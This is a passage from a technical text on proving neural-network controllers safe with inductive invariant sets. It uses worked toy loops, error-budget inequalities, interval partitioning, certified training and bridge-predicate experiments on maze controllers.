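The verifier adds JᵤC to Jₓ before it multiplies by the box, so the result includes the controller's stabilising effect. In loop A, Jₓ = 1.2, Jᵤ = 1 and C = −0.6, and the expression becomes 0.6·[−1, 1] + [−0.1, 0.1], the same calculation as before. For a nonlinear plant, the derivatives vary over the box, and the width of their ranges adds to the error.

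The shape that encloses the result can spoil a proof even if every limit is exact. For loop B, take the triangle p ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, p + v ≤ 1. It is inductive. Over this triangle the next position is at most 1, reached from (1, 0), and the next speed is at most 0.9, reached from (0, 1). A verifier that stores these two limits as a box must include the corner (1, 0.9), where the sum is 1.9. If it bounds the sum directly, the upper line for the ReLU gives u ≤ −v, and

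p′ + v′ = p + 1.1v + 0.1u ≤ p + v ≤ 1.

A template is a list of directions, such as p + v, in which the verifier computes bounds on the set. Everett and colleagues found that their sets became tighter as they went from 4 to 8 to 35 directions, while computing time grew in proportion to the number of directions. The right directions are easy to guess for loop B, but in higher dimensions, as Hu and colleagues note, finding them can be prohibitively hard, and ellipsoids scale better. Harapanahalli and colleagues instead change the coordinates so that the axes follow the natural motions of the linearised loop. For a model of two vehicles with eight state variables, they took 0.38 seconds to prove that a box aligned with these axes is invariant.

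Rounding errors are usually around 10⁻¹⁶, which is negligible when the margin is 0.3 but not for the triangle in loop B, where the margin is zero. There, the state (0, 1) moves to (0.1, 0.9), whose sum is exactly 1. Because binary floating-point numbers cannot represent 0.1 exactly and a sound verifier rounds upper bounds upwards, it computes a sum of about 1.0000000000000002 and rejects the set. Calculating with exact fractions solves this problem.

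### The error budget

One inequality determines whether all these errors together are acceptable. Suppose S is a polytope with the conditions aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. Let hᵢ be the true maximum of aᵢ·f(x) over S, and let the verifier compute the limit hᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is its error in that direction. The check succeeds if hᵢ + eᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, in other words if

eᵢ ≤ bᵢ − hᵢ.

The right-hand side is the margin in direction i. Loop A has a margin of 0.3 on both sides of [−1, 1]. The interval analysis has an error of 1.0 with one cell, 0.5 with two and 0.267 with three, so only the three-cell error is within the margin.

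Now suppose that the verifier's limits are too wide by a fixed amount δ on each side, whatever the set. For c ≤ 5/7 the margin of [−c, c] is c − 0.5c = 0.5c, so the proof requires c ≥ 2δ. For larger c the margin is c − (1.2c − 0.5) = 0.5 − 0.2c, so it requires c ≤ 2.5 − 5δ. The provable intervals are those with

2δ ≤ c ≤ 2.5 − 5δ.

| Error δ | Provable values of c |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 to 2.45 |
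| 0.1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 5/14 (about 0.357) | 5/7 only |

No interval is provable if the error exceeds 5/14. The set must also contain Init, so c must be at least 1.5, which limits the error to 0.2.

At the upper end the margin vanishes because the boundary point of the largest inductive set maps to itself, f(2.5) = 2.5. The margin also vanishes somewhere on the boundary whenever Safe is closed, bounded and connected, f is continuous, and the largest inductive subset M is non-empty but smaller than Safe. If f(M) kept a positive distance from the boundary of M, safe states slightly outside M would also map into M. Adding them would give a larger inductive subset, contradicting the definition of M. So if the safety property is not inductive, a verifier with any fixed error cannot prove that M is inductive, and the engineer has to propose a smaller set. How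 much smaller depends on the dynamics. In loop A the margin grows by only 0.2 for each unit by which c shrinks, so c must shrink by five units for every unit of error.

The lower end arises from the equilibrium at 0. The image of any set around the equilibrium contains the equilibrium, so the margin cannot exceed the distance from the equilibrium to the set's boundary. As the set shrinks, this distance falls below δ. An error that shrinks with the set need not cause this problem, but if it shrinks too slowly, it can make the check fail at every size, as happened with the factor of 1.9.

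With a fixed error of δ, the verifier can prove exactly those sets that would remain inductive if a physical disturbance of up to δ pushed the state at every step. In loop B, such a disturbance could move a stopped cart forward by δ at each step until it passed the wall. A fixed error in position, however small, therefore prevents the verifier from proving any non-empty set within p ≤ 1 for loop B. The earlier proof of the triangle succeeds because the equation for p′ is linear and exact arithmetic introduces no error.

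In the two-vehicle experiment, the sets that could be proven invariant also had both an upper and a lower size limit. Starting from one proven set, Harapanahalli and colleagues computed a family of 93 nested invariant sets in about 40 seconds. They enlarged the set until the test failed, and shrank it until the computed bounds prevented further shrinking. Their model includes small disturbances in the vehicles' accelerations, so analysis error is not the only cause of the lower limit.

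### The tightest possible box

An inclusion function takes a box of states and returns bounds on f over that box. Harapanahalli and colleagues call it *minimal* if the bounds on each coordinate are the true minimum and maximum. Their continuous-time test bounds the velocity on each face of a box and checks that it never points outwards. The test is exact when the inclusion function is minimal, because if the tightest bound on a face has the wrong sign, some state on that face moves out of the box.

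If the exact maximum of a state coordinate after one step lies outside the box, the starting state that produces it is a true counterexample to induction. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that, for a linear plant and a ReLU network, a mixed-integer linear program can compute the minimal inclusion function. Such programs are tractable for small networks. If the check fails with these exact bounds, the engineer needs a different set, because a better analysis of the same box cannot help.

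Abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation in program analysis, generalizes this idea. The verifier works in an abstract domain, which is a family of simple sets such as boxes. Ranzato (2020), in *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants*, assumes that every set has a smallest enclosing member of the family. This holds for boxes and for templates with fixed directions, but not for polygons in general, since a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon. The best abstract transformer takes a member of the family, applies the true map and returns the smallest member that contains the result. For boxes, this is the minimal inclusion function.

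Ranzato proves that some member of the family is an inductive proof of a safety property exactly when the best abstraction of the system suffices to prove the property. One can therefore start with the smallest box around Init, repeatedly enlarge it to cover its own image, and check whether the limit is safe. In loop A, the box [−1.5, 1.5] maps into [−1.3, 1.3], so it is already inductive. In loop B, the first box has p = 0 and speeds from 0 to 1. The top speed stays in the box because Init contains it, so the upper limit of p grows by 0.1 in each round and passes the wall in the eleventh. No box can prove loop B safe, even if the verifier makes no error in any coordinate.

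The smallest box containing every state that loop B reaches is 0 ≤ p ≤ 0.55, 0 ≤ v ≤ 1, which is safe. But the box is not inductive, because it also contains the state p = 0.55, v = 1, which no run reaches and from which the cart moves out of the box. In this case the failure comes from using only boxes to represent sets, and adding a bound on p + v fixes it.

### Proof rules that allow for numerical error

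*Numerically-Robust Inductive Proof Rules for Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Gao, Kapinski and colleagues, 2019) builds a margin into the conditions of the proof. The paper uses barrier functions in continuous time. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state, and the set to prove invariant is B ≤ 0. The usual rule requires B to decrease along the motion wherever B = 0. This condition is hard to check numerically because a solver cannot locate the surface B = 0 exactly or distinguish a rate of zero from a slightly negative one.

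Their first rule, for a "Type 1" ε-barrier, has two conditions:

- every run starts with B ≤ −ε;
- there is a γ > 0 such that, wherever B = −ε, B decreases at a rate of at least γ.

The region between B = −ε and B = 0 is a buffer that no run enters. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0, the conditions tolerate some positive numerical error δ. A sufficiently precise solver will therefore confirm any function that satisfies the rule. The standard rule lacks this guarantee because a true condition with no slack can remain undecided at every finite precision.

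Applied to loop A, the rule would require f to map [−c, c] into [−c + ε, c − ε], which again holds exactly when 2ε ≤ c ≤ 2.5 − 5ε. The rule excludes in advance the sets that a numerical solver could not be expected to prove, but it does not widen the range. Gao and colleagues found a similar upper limit in the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear example whose stable region ends at a closed orbit. A state on the orbit stays on it, just as 2.5 stays at 2.5 in loop A. They proved a barrier inside the orbit with ε = 10⁻⁵ and report that barriers very close to the orbit become numerically sensitive.

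The "Type 2" rule lets the state leave the set B ≤ −ε temporarily, provided B never exceeds some level that is still below zero. After a fixed time T, every state that started in the set must satisfy B < −ε. In one example, part of the set was outside after 0.14 and 0.28 units of time, but all of it was back inside by 0.4. A simple shape that is not invariant can therefore still be used in a safety proof. However, the solver has to compute the motion over the whole period T instead of checking a single surface, and any over-approximation in that computation reduces the same margin.

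## Irregular controller behaviour near the boundary

Loop A keeps a margin near the edge of a set because its controller pushes back with its full force of 0.5 wherever |x| exceeds 5/7. A trained network can match this rule over most of the range but deviate from it in a short stretch near the edge. The true loop leaves the set if the network's action there is too weak. If the network's output changes steeply there, the loop may stay inside while the verifier's bounds become too wide. One small change to loop A can produce both effects.

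### A weak stretch in loop A

Suppose a network reproduces loop A's controller everywhere except around x = 2 and x = −2. Its output rises from −0.5 to −0.3 as x goes from 1.94 to 1.95, stays at −0.3 up to x = 2.0, and is back at −0.5 at x = 2.01. The two ramps have a slope of 20 in magnitude, compared with 0.7 for the original controller. For x ≥ 0, four extra ReLUs produce this:

π̃(x) = π(x) + 20·[ReLU(x − 1.94) − ReLU(x − 1.95) − ReLU(x − 2.0) + ReLU(x − 2.01)].

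Four mirrored units do the same on the negative side. Runs from Init = [−1.5, 1.5] never reach either stretch, so the loop is as safe as before.

The candidate sets are again the intervals [−c, c], and by symmetry only the upper end matters. Up to c = 1.94 nothing has changed. On the first ramp the loop is f(x) = 21.2x − 39.3, so f(c) ≤ c holds as long as c ≤ 39.3/20.2, about 1.9455. This endpoint maps to itself, which will matter for k-induction. For c between 1.9455 and 2.0, the endpoint moves outwards. For 2.0 ≤ c < 2.1, the endpoint may move inwards, but the set is still not inductive because it contains the state 2.0, which moves to 1.2 × 2.0 − 0.3 = 2.1. From c = 2.1 onwards the set contains that successor too, and only the old condition remains, 1.2c − 0.5 ≤ c. The interval is therefore inductive for c up to about 1.9455 and for 2.1 ≤ c ≤ 2.5, but not in between.

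The set with c = 2.05 is not inductive. Shrinking it to c = 2.0 does not fix this, and an engineer would have to go down to c ≈ 1.9455. Enlarging it to c = 2.1 does fix it, because the state rises only briefly, going from 2.0 to 2.1 and then to 2.02, 1.924 and 1.809. This works only if the safety property allows states up to 2.1. If the property is |x| ≤ 2, a loop that starts at 2.0 violates it, and the largest inductive subset is the interval with c ≈ 1.9455.

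For the property |x| ≤ 2.05, the largest inductive subset is not an interval. From 2.02, the system moves to 1.924 and stays safe forever, but from 1.96, which is closer to the centre, it moves to 2.052 and violates the property. A search restricted to intervals therefore cannot find the largest inductive subset.

### A steep slope as a source of analysis error

For c = 2.2, the true image is [−2.14, 2.14] with either controller, so the irregular stretch does not reduce the margin of 0.06. Interval arithmetic nevertheless needs many more cells for the irregular controller. The table shows the computed upper limit on the next state, which must not exceed 2.2.

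| Cells | Original controller | Irregular controller |
|---|---|---|
| 3 equal | 2.14 | 2.34 |
| 6 or 12 equal | 2.14 | 2.34 |
| 24 equal | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 5, with cuts at ±2.05 and ±0.733 | 2.14 | 2.16 |

With three cells, the right-hand one runs from 0.733 to 2.2. The verifier combines the largest state, 2.2, with the weakest control, −0.3, although the network outputs −0.3 only for x between 1.95 and 2.0. The reported exit at 2.34 is therefore spurious. A cut anywhere between 2.01 and 2.083 separates the state 2.2 from the states where the network outputs −0.3, which is why five well-placed cells achieve the same result as 24 equal ones.

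Repeatedly halving the original three cells first produces a proof at 24 cells. The smallest number of equal cells that works is 23, but 38 to 44 equal cells fail again because the cell containing 2.0 then extends beyond 2.083. Once a proof succeeds, halving its cells never makes it fail in this way.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, attribute the growth of interval bounds to how fast the closed loop pulls neighbouring states apart, how wide the cell is, and how loose the bounds on the network are. Their program estimates the growth for each cell and splits the cells where it is largest. On a benchmark, it was 33 per cent more accurate than earlier partitioning methods and took a quarter of the time. In the modified loop A, such a program would split only the cells near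 1.94 and 2.01.

Methods that use one slope limit, or Lipschitz constant, for the whole network cannot use this. The constant is a number L such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Suppose a verifier evaluates the controller at the centre of each cell and allows the output to vary by L times half the cell's width in either direction. It needs 26 equal cells to prove [−2.2, 2.2] inductive with L = 0.7, but 734 with L = 20, because the larger limit has to allow for ramps anywhere.

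Bounding each ReLU separately loosens the bounds further, because the four extra units nearly cancel each other but their relaxations do not. On the cell from 0.733 to 2.2, the usual rule gives the two subtracted units the lower line 0, while the upper lines of the other two reach 0.26 and 0.19 at x = 2.2. The sum of these two values, multiplied by 20, adds 9 to the computed control and raises the upper limit on the next state to 11.14. If the verifier cuts the set at the four corners of the stretch, each extra unit is either active or inactive throughout each cell, so the bounds are exact.

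Interval arithmetic cannot prove the set inductive for c = 2.1, however small the cells are. The set is inductive, but its margin is zero because 2.0 moves exactly to 2.1. However the verifier divides the set, some cell contains 2.0 and extends to a larger value b. The control on that cell can be as weak as −0.3, so the computed upper bound on the next state is at least 1.2b − 0.3, which exceeds 2.1. A verifier that keeps x as a variable, cuts exactly at 2.0 and uses exact fractions can prove this set inductive.

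### Where the irregularity comes from

Many learned controllers imitate model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller plans the inputs that minimise a cost over a fixed horizon while respecting limits on states and inputs, then applies only the first input. Planning at every step is slow. In a simulated chemical reactor, it took 20.7 milliseconds per step on average, while a network trained to imitate the planner took 0.59 milliseconds (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*).

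The planner is hard to imitate because the formula for its input changes from one region of states to another. For a linear plant with linear limits and a quadratic cost, the planned input is a linear function of the state plus a constant on each region, and each region corresponds to one combination of limits that the plan touches. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) show 261 regions for a double integrator, which has only two state variables, with a ten-step horizon. They warn that the loop may become unstable if the network misses a transition between regions. Some of these transitions lie close to the edge of the safe set, because limits on the state start to affect the plan as the state approaches them.

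Training data are also often sparse near the boundary. *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control* (2023) describes networks that learn the future cost of a plan instead of the control input. The resulting inputs had a tail of larger errors, mainly from mispredictions near the boundary of the feasible states. The function being learned has a kink at that boundary, and the approximation reproduces the kink exactly only if a training sample lies on it. In *Failing with Grace* (2021), Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos likewise expect a robot controller trained on safe trajectories to be safe only near those trajectories.

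Some networks imitate a safety filter, which changes another controller's input only when that input endangers the safe set, and then as little as possible. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) train a network on such a filter in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*. Under their assumptions, the filter's output has no jumps, but its correction starts only when the safety condition becomes active. The filter can also bring the system to rest at states where the original controller would have kept it moving.

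A reward that changes abruptly at the limit can produce an even sharper switch. Suppose reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, gives loop B a large fixed penalty for passing the wall and a small penalty for braking. If p + d(v) is just below 1, only full braking avoids the large penalty. If it is just above 1, the crash is unavoidable and braking only adds to the total penalty, so coasting is best. The best action therefore jumps from full braking to none exactly at the boundary of M, the largest inductive subset. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the network can only approximate this jump with a steep ramp nearby, and it brakes too weakly wherever the ramp lies inside M. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the reward, not from measurements. A penalty that shrinks when the crash comes later would still favour braking.

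A network trained to imitate another controller can satisfy its constraints. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) describes a network trained on 1.5 million samples whose motor torque was off by 0.093 per cent on average. It satisfied all constraints, including a limit of 0.012 metres on the position of the hammer. But a small average error does not rule out a large error on a short stretch near the boundary. Over [−2.2, 2.2], the irregular controller of loop A differs from the original by 0.0055 on average, about 0.5 per cent of the control range. If the stretch where they differ were one tenth as wide and ended at the same place, the average would fall to 0.05 per cent, but the state 2.0 would still move to 2.1.

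Test runs can also understate the largest error. Alsmeier and colleagues trained a second network to control the height of a drone, with a thrust between −30 and 30 newtons. Its largest error was 1.35 newtons along 100 simulated runs, but 1.92 newtons over the 1.2 million training points, which covered the whole operating region. The network may be less accurate in states the runs seldom reach, although the training set was also about forty times as large as the sample from the runs and would probably contain a larger maximum for that reason alone.

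### Limiting the slope, and what it costs

Limiting the network's slope reduces the size of short irregularities. A limit of 0.7 still allows the original controller of loop A, but a deviation that begins and ends within a width of 0.07 can weaken the control by at most 0.7 × 0.035 = 0.0245, instead of 0.2. All intervals with c between 1.5 and 2.37 would then remain inductive.

Alsmeier and colleagues combine such a limit with dense training data to obtain a guarantee. Let d be the distance from a state to the nearest training sample. Between the two points, the planner's input changes by at most its own slope times d, and the network's output by at most the network's slope times d. The network's error at the state is therefore at most

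(slope of the planner + slope of the network) × d + largest training error.

For the reactor, which has four state variables, the planner's slope was estimated at 3.15, and the network's was capped at 3.5 by repeatedly scaling down the weights during training. The total error allowed was 0.05, a tenth of the input range. Setting aside 0.01 of this for the training error left 0.04 for the error between samples. The two slopes add up to 6.65, so every state has to lie within 0.04/6.65, or about 0.006, of a sample. Covering the region at that spacing took 6.4 million samples. The cap did little harm to accuracy, as the largest training error was 0.0014.

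By the same formula and with the same allowances, a network that imitates loop A's controller on [−2.2, 2.2] needs 77 samples if its slope is capped at 0.7, but 1,139 if its slope can be as high as 20. The ratio is about 15 in one dimension and roughly 48,000 in four. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a change to training that lowers the required sample density.

The guarantee is weakest where the planner switches. It holds only if the nearest sample lies in the same smooth region of the planner as the state, which dense sampling alone does not ensure. The planner's slope in the reactor example is also an estimate from 10,000 points. In four dimensions, a steep region one hundredth the width of the domain along each axis fills 10⁻⁸ of the volume, so 10,000 points would almost certainly miss it.

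The planner must also leave room for the network's remaining error, whose possible effect grows over the planning horizon. In the drone example, the allowed error was 3 newtons and the horizon was 30 steps. By the last step, the planner had to give up 31 per cent of the permitted range of heights and 37 per cent of the range of speeds.

Capping the controller's slope lower than the task requires makes the control worse. With a cap of 0.3 in loop A, the state near zero is multiplied by 0.9 at each step instead of 0.5. Starting from x = 1, the original controller brings the state below 0.1 in 4 steps and the capped one in 22. The margin of [−1.5, 1.5] falls from 0.2 to 0.15. With a slope below 0.2, the controller could not stabilise the loop.

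Another approach is to smooth the planner before the network imitates it, most simply by averaging the planner's control input over random shifts of the state. Pfrommer and colleagues give an example in which this destroys stability: x′ = 2x + u, where u is −2x clipped to [−1, 1]. Without smoothing, the largest inductive interval is [−1, 1] and the best margin, at c = 0.5, is 0.5. With uniform shifts between −0.9 and 0.9, the largest inductive interval is [−0.8, 0.8] and the best margin is only 0.05. If the shifts extend beyond ±1, the state 0 becomes unstable. A controller that is smoother and easier to bound can be harder to prove safe, because the margin shrinks faster than the analysis error.

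Pfrommer and colleagues instead replace each hard limit in the planner with a logarithmic penalty that grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit. If η is the weight of the penalty, the planned inputs differ from the original ones by at most a constant times √η. The smoothed planner's slope does not grow as η shrinks, because it is a weighted average of the slopes of the original pieces. The smoothed planner still respects the limits, and in their experiments it did better than random shifts. Some trade-off remains, because near a kink any smooth approximation with an error of at most ε must change its slope at a rate of at least a constant divided by ε.

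### Training against the verifier's bounds

An inductive proof needs the controller to behave regularly only where the margin is small, but a slope limit applies equally at every state. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, therefore include the invariance test in the training objective. They choose a polytope in advance and bound the outward velocity on each of its faces, as in the continuous-time test for boxes. Training penalises any bound above −ε, for a small positive ε, and stops once the bounds show that no state moves outwards through any face.

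The penalty acts on both effects of an irregular controller, since the computed bound includes the true outward motion and the analysis error. A discrete-time version for loop A would penalise the irregular controller on [−2.2, 2.2] with three cells because the computed limit, 2.34, lies outside the set, even though the true loop never leaves it. Training would then flatten the controller around 2.0.

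Harapanahalli and Coogan tested the method on a model of a Segway, a self-balancing vehicle, with three state variables and an uncertainty of 2 per cent in each of its 11 parameters. Training took 11.4 seconds after 139 seconds of preparation. They compared it with the method in *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which trains the network first and then checks samples along the boundary of the set. That method took 2,758 seconds, but its invariant set had a volume of 0.158, about a hundred times the 0.00152 of the faster method. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect their set is smaller because their polytope is fixed, whereas the *FI-ODE* method can shape its set during training.

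The method scales well. Training time rose from 7 seconds for a platoon of 4 vehicles (8 state variables) to about 17 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables), plus up to 8 minutes of preparation. The polytopes bound each vehicle's position, its speed and the sum of the two, and this sum is the same kind of direction that the triangle in loop B needed. The invariance penalty was the whole objective in these runs, so the results do not show how much the certificate would reduce driving performance.

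Vlantis and colleagues use a similar penalty in discrete time. They split the safe set into cells, compute an over-approximation of each cell's successors, and penalise its overlap with the unsafe states. After each round of training, they split the cells with large overlap again. If some overlap remains, the method bounds how far the robot may stray into the unsafe region but does not prove invariance.

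*ShardNet* (2026) builds the constraint into the network's architecture, so that training cannot violate it, and demonstrates this on double integrators. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with a distance measure under which neighbouring runs provably approach each other. This avoids a global slope limit, which is overly conservative, but the paper leaves the proof that runs stay inside the certified region to future work. It also leaves open how to enforce bounded inputs, such as the clipped control in loop A.

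## Refining the analysis and sorting failed checks

When a verifier cannot prove F(S) ⊆ S and returns a state x from which the loop seems to leave S, the quickest next step is to compute f(x), which takes one evaluation of the network and one of the plant equation. If f(x) lies in S, the counterexample is spurious and the analysis needs refining. If f(x) lies outside S, x is a true counterexample to induction, and the next step is to determine whether any run from Init reaches x.

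The modified loop A, whose controller is too weak around x = 2, illustrates the second question. With S = [−2.05, 2.05], the state 2.0 moves to 2.1 and leaves the set. If runs start in [−1.5, 1.5], none of them reaches 2.0, so the loop is safe and only S has to change. If runs start in [−2, 2] and the safety property is |x| ≤ 2.05, the same step is a real violation, and the controller has to change. If runs start in [−2, 2] but the property allows states up to 2.3, the step is harmless because the state then returns towards zero. In that case no subset of S can prove safety, because a usable set must contain every reachable state, including 2.1, so the engineer has to enlarge S.

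A single run that arrives at x shows that x is reachable. Showing that x is unreachable is harder because it requires a set that contains every run and excludes x, and finding one is close to the engineer's original problem. In loop B, the sum p + d(v) stays constant during a run, which provided such a set and ruled out (1, 0.5). Without a quantity like this, one can enclose the states that the loop occupies in, say, its first 50 steps, but this excludes x only for those steps. It also helps to simulate the loop forward from x. If that run becomes unsafe, no inductive subset of the safe set contains x, so the candidate has to shrink (the next section covers such repairs).

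Finding that a counterexample is spurious shows only that the tested state stays in S at the next step. On the cell [1, 2.05] of the modified loop, interval arithmetic combines the largest state, 2.05, with the weakest control, −0.3, and gives a next state of 2.16. The true successor of 2.05 is 1.96, which is in S. But the cell also contains 2.0, whose true successor is outside S. The whole cell therefore needs a tighter analysis after a spurious counterexample.

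### Failed checks without a concrete state

A verifier that works with bounds may have no state to report. For the original loop A on [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives a limit of 1.7 by combining the state x = 1 with the control at x = −1, so the engineer has no single state whose successor could be computed. Linear bounds are a little more helpful, because an upper bound such as 0.6x + 0.1 is largest at x = 1 and the engineer can test that state. However, f may be largest at a different state.

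Many programs therefore search separately for a concrete exit. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a state in the direction that increases the violation and puts it back into the cell whenever it goes outside. The search can miss an exit, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

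Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, apply the verification program alpha-beta-CROWN to the one-step condition. They treat the whole loop as one function from one state to the next and use the candidate box as both the input region and the required bound on the output. If the program returns "unknown", the box may or may not be inductive. Song and colleagues consider a certification authority that receives a finished controller from a vendor. The authority cannot retrain the network, so it can respond to "unknown" only by running a longer or better analysis or by trying a different set.

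### Bridge predicates

Zhou and Tripakis make the one-step condition easier to check by dividing it into two. Let S be the candidate set, s a state and a the network's output. They look for a condition on s and a, the bridge predicate, such that

- whenever s lies in S and a is the network's output at s, the bridge holds;
- whenever the bridge holds, the plant moves from s under a to a state in S.

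Together these conditions imply that S is inductive. A neural-network verifier can handle the first because it doesn't involve the plant. The second doesn't involve the network, so it is a small problem for a general solver such as Z3.

The simplest kind of bridge restricts only the output, which is not always enough. Suppose a controller decides when to reset the modulo-4 counter. The counter returns to 0 if a ≥ 0 and goes up by one if a < 0. The controller outputs −1 at s = 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at s = 3, so the set {0, 1, 2, 3} is inductive. The outputs over this set are −1 and 1, so the strongest condition on the output alone is "a = −1 or a = 1". This condition allows s = 3 with a = −1, which leads to 4. The controller never outputs −1 at s = 3, but no bridge over the output alone can rule that out, so none can prove the set inductive.

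The loss is the same as in loop A when interval arithmetic combines x = 1 with a control of +0.5. A bridge that mentions the state as well avoids it:

(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1).

Zhou and Tripakis prove that a bridge over states and outputs exists for every inductive set, since a full description of S and the network can serve as one. That bridge is useless in practice because it turns the second condition back into the original problem. A useful bridge has to be much simpler than the network and still precise enough.

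Their program builds it from cells. If the cells C₁, …, Cₙ cover S, and the network's output on Cᵢ always lies within certain limits Lᵢ, the bridge is

(s in C₁ and a in L₁) or … or (s in Cₙ and a in Lₙ).

The first condition then holds by construction, and the second falls apart into n small checks, one for each cell.

### Splitting, proving and refuting

The algorithm keeps a queue of cells, which at first contains only S itself, and repeats four steps:

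1. Take a cell from the queue and compute limits on the network's output over it.
2. Ask Z3 whether every state in the cell, combined with every output within the limits, leads into S. If so, the cell is finished.
3. If not, ask whether every such combination leads out of S. If so, stop, because S is not inductive.
4. If neither holds, halve the cell along every axis and add the pieces to the queue.

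An empty queue means that S is inductive. Step 2 may fail just because the limits on the output are too loose, so step 3 is needed. But if all combinations lead out of S, the true one does too, and every state in the cell is a counterexample to induction.

With exact limits on the control, the algorithm needs three splits for [−1, 1] in loop A. The whole interval and both halves fail, as before. On [0.5, 1] the control is at most −0.35, so the upper limit is 1.2 − 0.35 = 0.85. On [0, 0.5] the upper limit is 0.6. The negative side is symmetrical, so four cells complete the proof.

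In loop B, the algorithm can refute the safe set, restricted to positions from 0 to 1, after four rounds of halving. The corner cell then contains positions and speeds from 0.9375 to 1. Even the slowest cart in that cell, starting farthest from the wall, moves to 0.9375 + 0.09375 = 1.03125, which is past the wall. After three rounds, the corner cell still includes carts that stay in front of the wall for another step, so step 3 does not yet apply.

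### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis tested the algorithm on neural-network controllers that steer a point through a plane. The network takes the position (x, y) as input and outputs a and b, and the point moves to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The point starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and it should reach a small target square without leaving the safe region, 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. For every network, the candidate set was a slightly smaller box, 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. The table compares their algorithm with Z3 run on the undivided condition.

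| Network | Z3, undivided (seconds) | Their algorithm (seconds) | Splits | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 12 | inductive |
| 2 × 40 | 113.69 | 0.70 | 13 | inductive |
| 2 × 48 | 410.14 | 0.52 | 10 | inductive |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | 8 | inductive |
| 2 × 64 | over 3,600 | 0.76 | 15 | inductive |
| 2 × 128 | over 3,600 | 2.21 | 64 | not inductive |
| 2 × 256 | over 3,600 | 1.68 | 27 | inductive |
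| 2 × 512 | over 3,600 | 3.04 | 60 | inductive |
| 2 × 1024 | over 3,600 | 1.94 | 38 | inductive |

In a second series, noise could reduce each movement by up to half, and the networks were retrained for these conditions. The candidate set was inductive for all nine, and the proofs took 8 to 102 splits. Each split replaces one cell with four, so the finished proofs have 25 to 307 cells.

The number of splits depends only loosely on the size of the network. In the first series, the largest network needed 38 splits and the one half its size needed 60. The steepness of the output within the candidate set probably matters more than the number of units, but the experiment used only one network per size, so it cannot separate the two effects.

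The 2 × 128 network is a good case for the sorting procedure. The refutation proves that the candidate box is not inductive, so a better analysis of that box cannot help. The controller may still be safe, because the box is smaller than the safe region and Zhou and Tripakis did not check whether any run reaches the refuted cell. In their appendix, they also report running NNV and JuliaReach, which compute reachable sets from the initial states, for 50 steps. Neither is listed as failing on this network, so it appears to be safe for at least that long, although JuliaReach analysed a continuous-time version of the maze. Most likely the loop is safe even though the box is not inductive, but a proof for unlimited time would need a different set. Zhou and Tripakis also state in the appendix that their own tool verified safety in all tested scenarios, which is not true of this network.

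NNV failed on the 2 × 40 and 2 × 512 networks, and JuliaReach failed on the 2 × 512 and 2 × 1024 networks. The computed sets crossed the edge of the safe region even though induction proves these loops safe. Over-approximation error accumulates over a 50-step analysis, while an inductive check starts from S and includes the error from only one step.

### The price of splitting

The maze has two state variables, and its proofs needed at most a few hundred cells. A simple calculation gives the number for larger problems. Suppose that on a cell of width w the verifier's limits are too wide by at most C·w^q, where C and q depend on the loop and the type of bound. The error budget requires this error to be no larger than the margin m, so

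C·w^q ≤ m, and therefore w ≤ (m/C)^(1/q).

If S is a box with n dimensions and sides of length ℓ, covering it with cells of this width takes about

(ℓ/w)ⁿ = ℓⁿ·(C/m)^(n/q) cells.

If C = 2 and m = 0.02, then m/C = 0.01. In a four-dimensional box with sides of length 2, q = 1 allows cells at most 0.01 wide, so there are 200 along each side and 200⁴ = 1.6 billion in total. With q = 2 the cells can be 0.1 wide, so there are 20 along each side and 160,000 in total. A program that processes tens of thousands of cells at once needs tens of thousands of batches for q = 1 but only a few for q = 2.

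For interval arithmetic, the exponent q is 1. In loop A, the interval arithmetic error on a cell of width w is at most 0.7w, where 0.7 is the controller's slope. The interval [−1, 1] has a margin of 0.3, so by the formula its cells can be up to 0.43 wide, and five are enough. In fact, three are enough, as calculated earlier, because the controller is constant beyond 5/7 and causes no error there.

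For smooth functions, linear bounds have q = 2, because the distance between a curve and a straight line over a short interval shrinks with the square of the interval's length. A ReLU is not smooth, and if a unit switches in the middle of a cell, the gap in its triangle relaxation is a quarter of its input range. That range is proportional to w, so q is only 1 there. In cells where no unit switches, the network is linear and the bounds are exact. If the plant is also linear, only the cells that a switching surface crosses need to be small. A flat surface parallel to one face of the box crosses about 200³ = 8 million of the 1.6 billion cells, so a program that splits only where necessary can avoid most of the work.

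By the same formula, halving the margin m in four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 16 for q = 1 and by 4 for q = 2. Choosing a set with twice the margin can therefore shorten the check more than using a much faster computer would.

### When splitting ends
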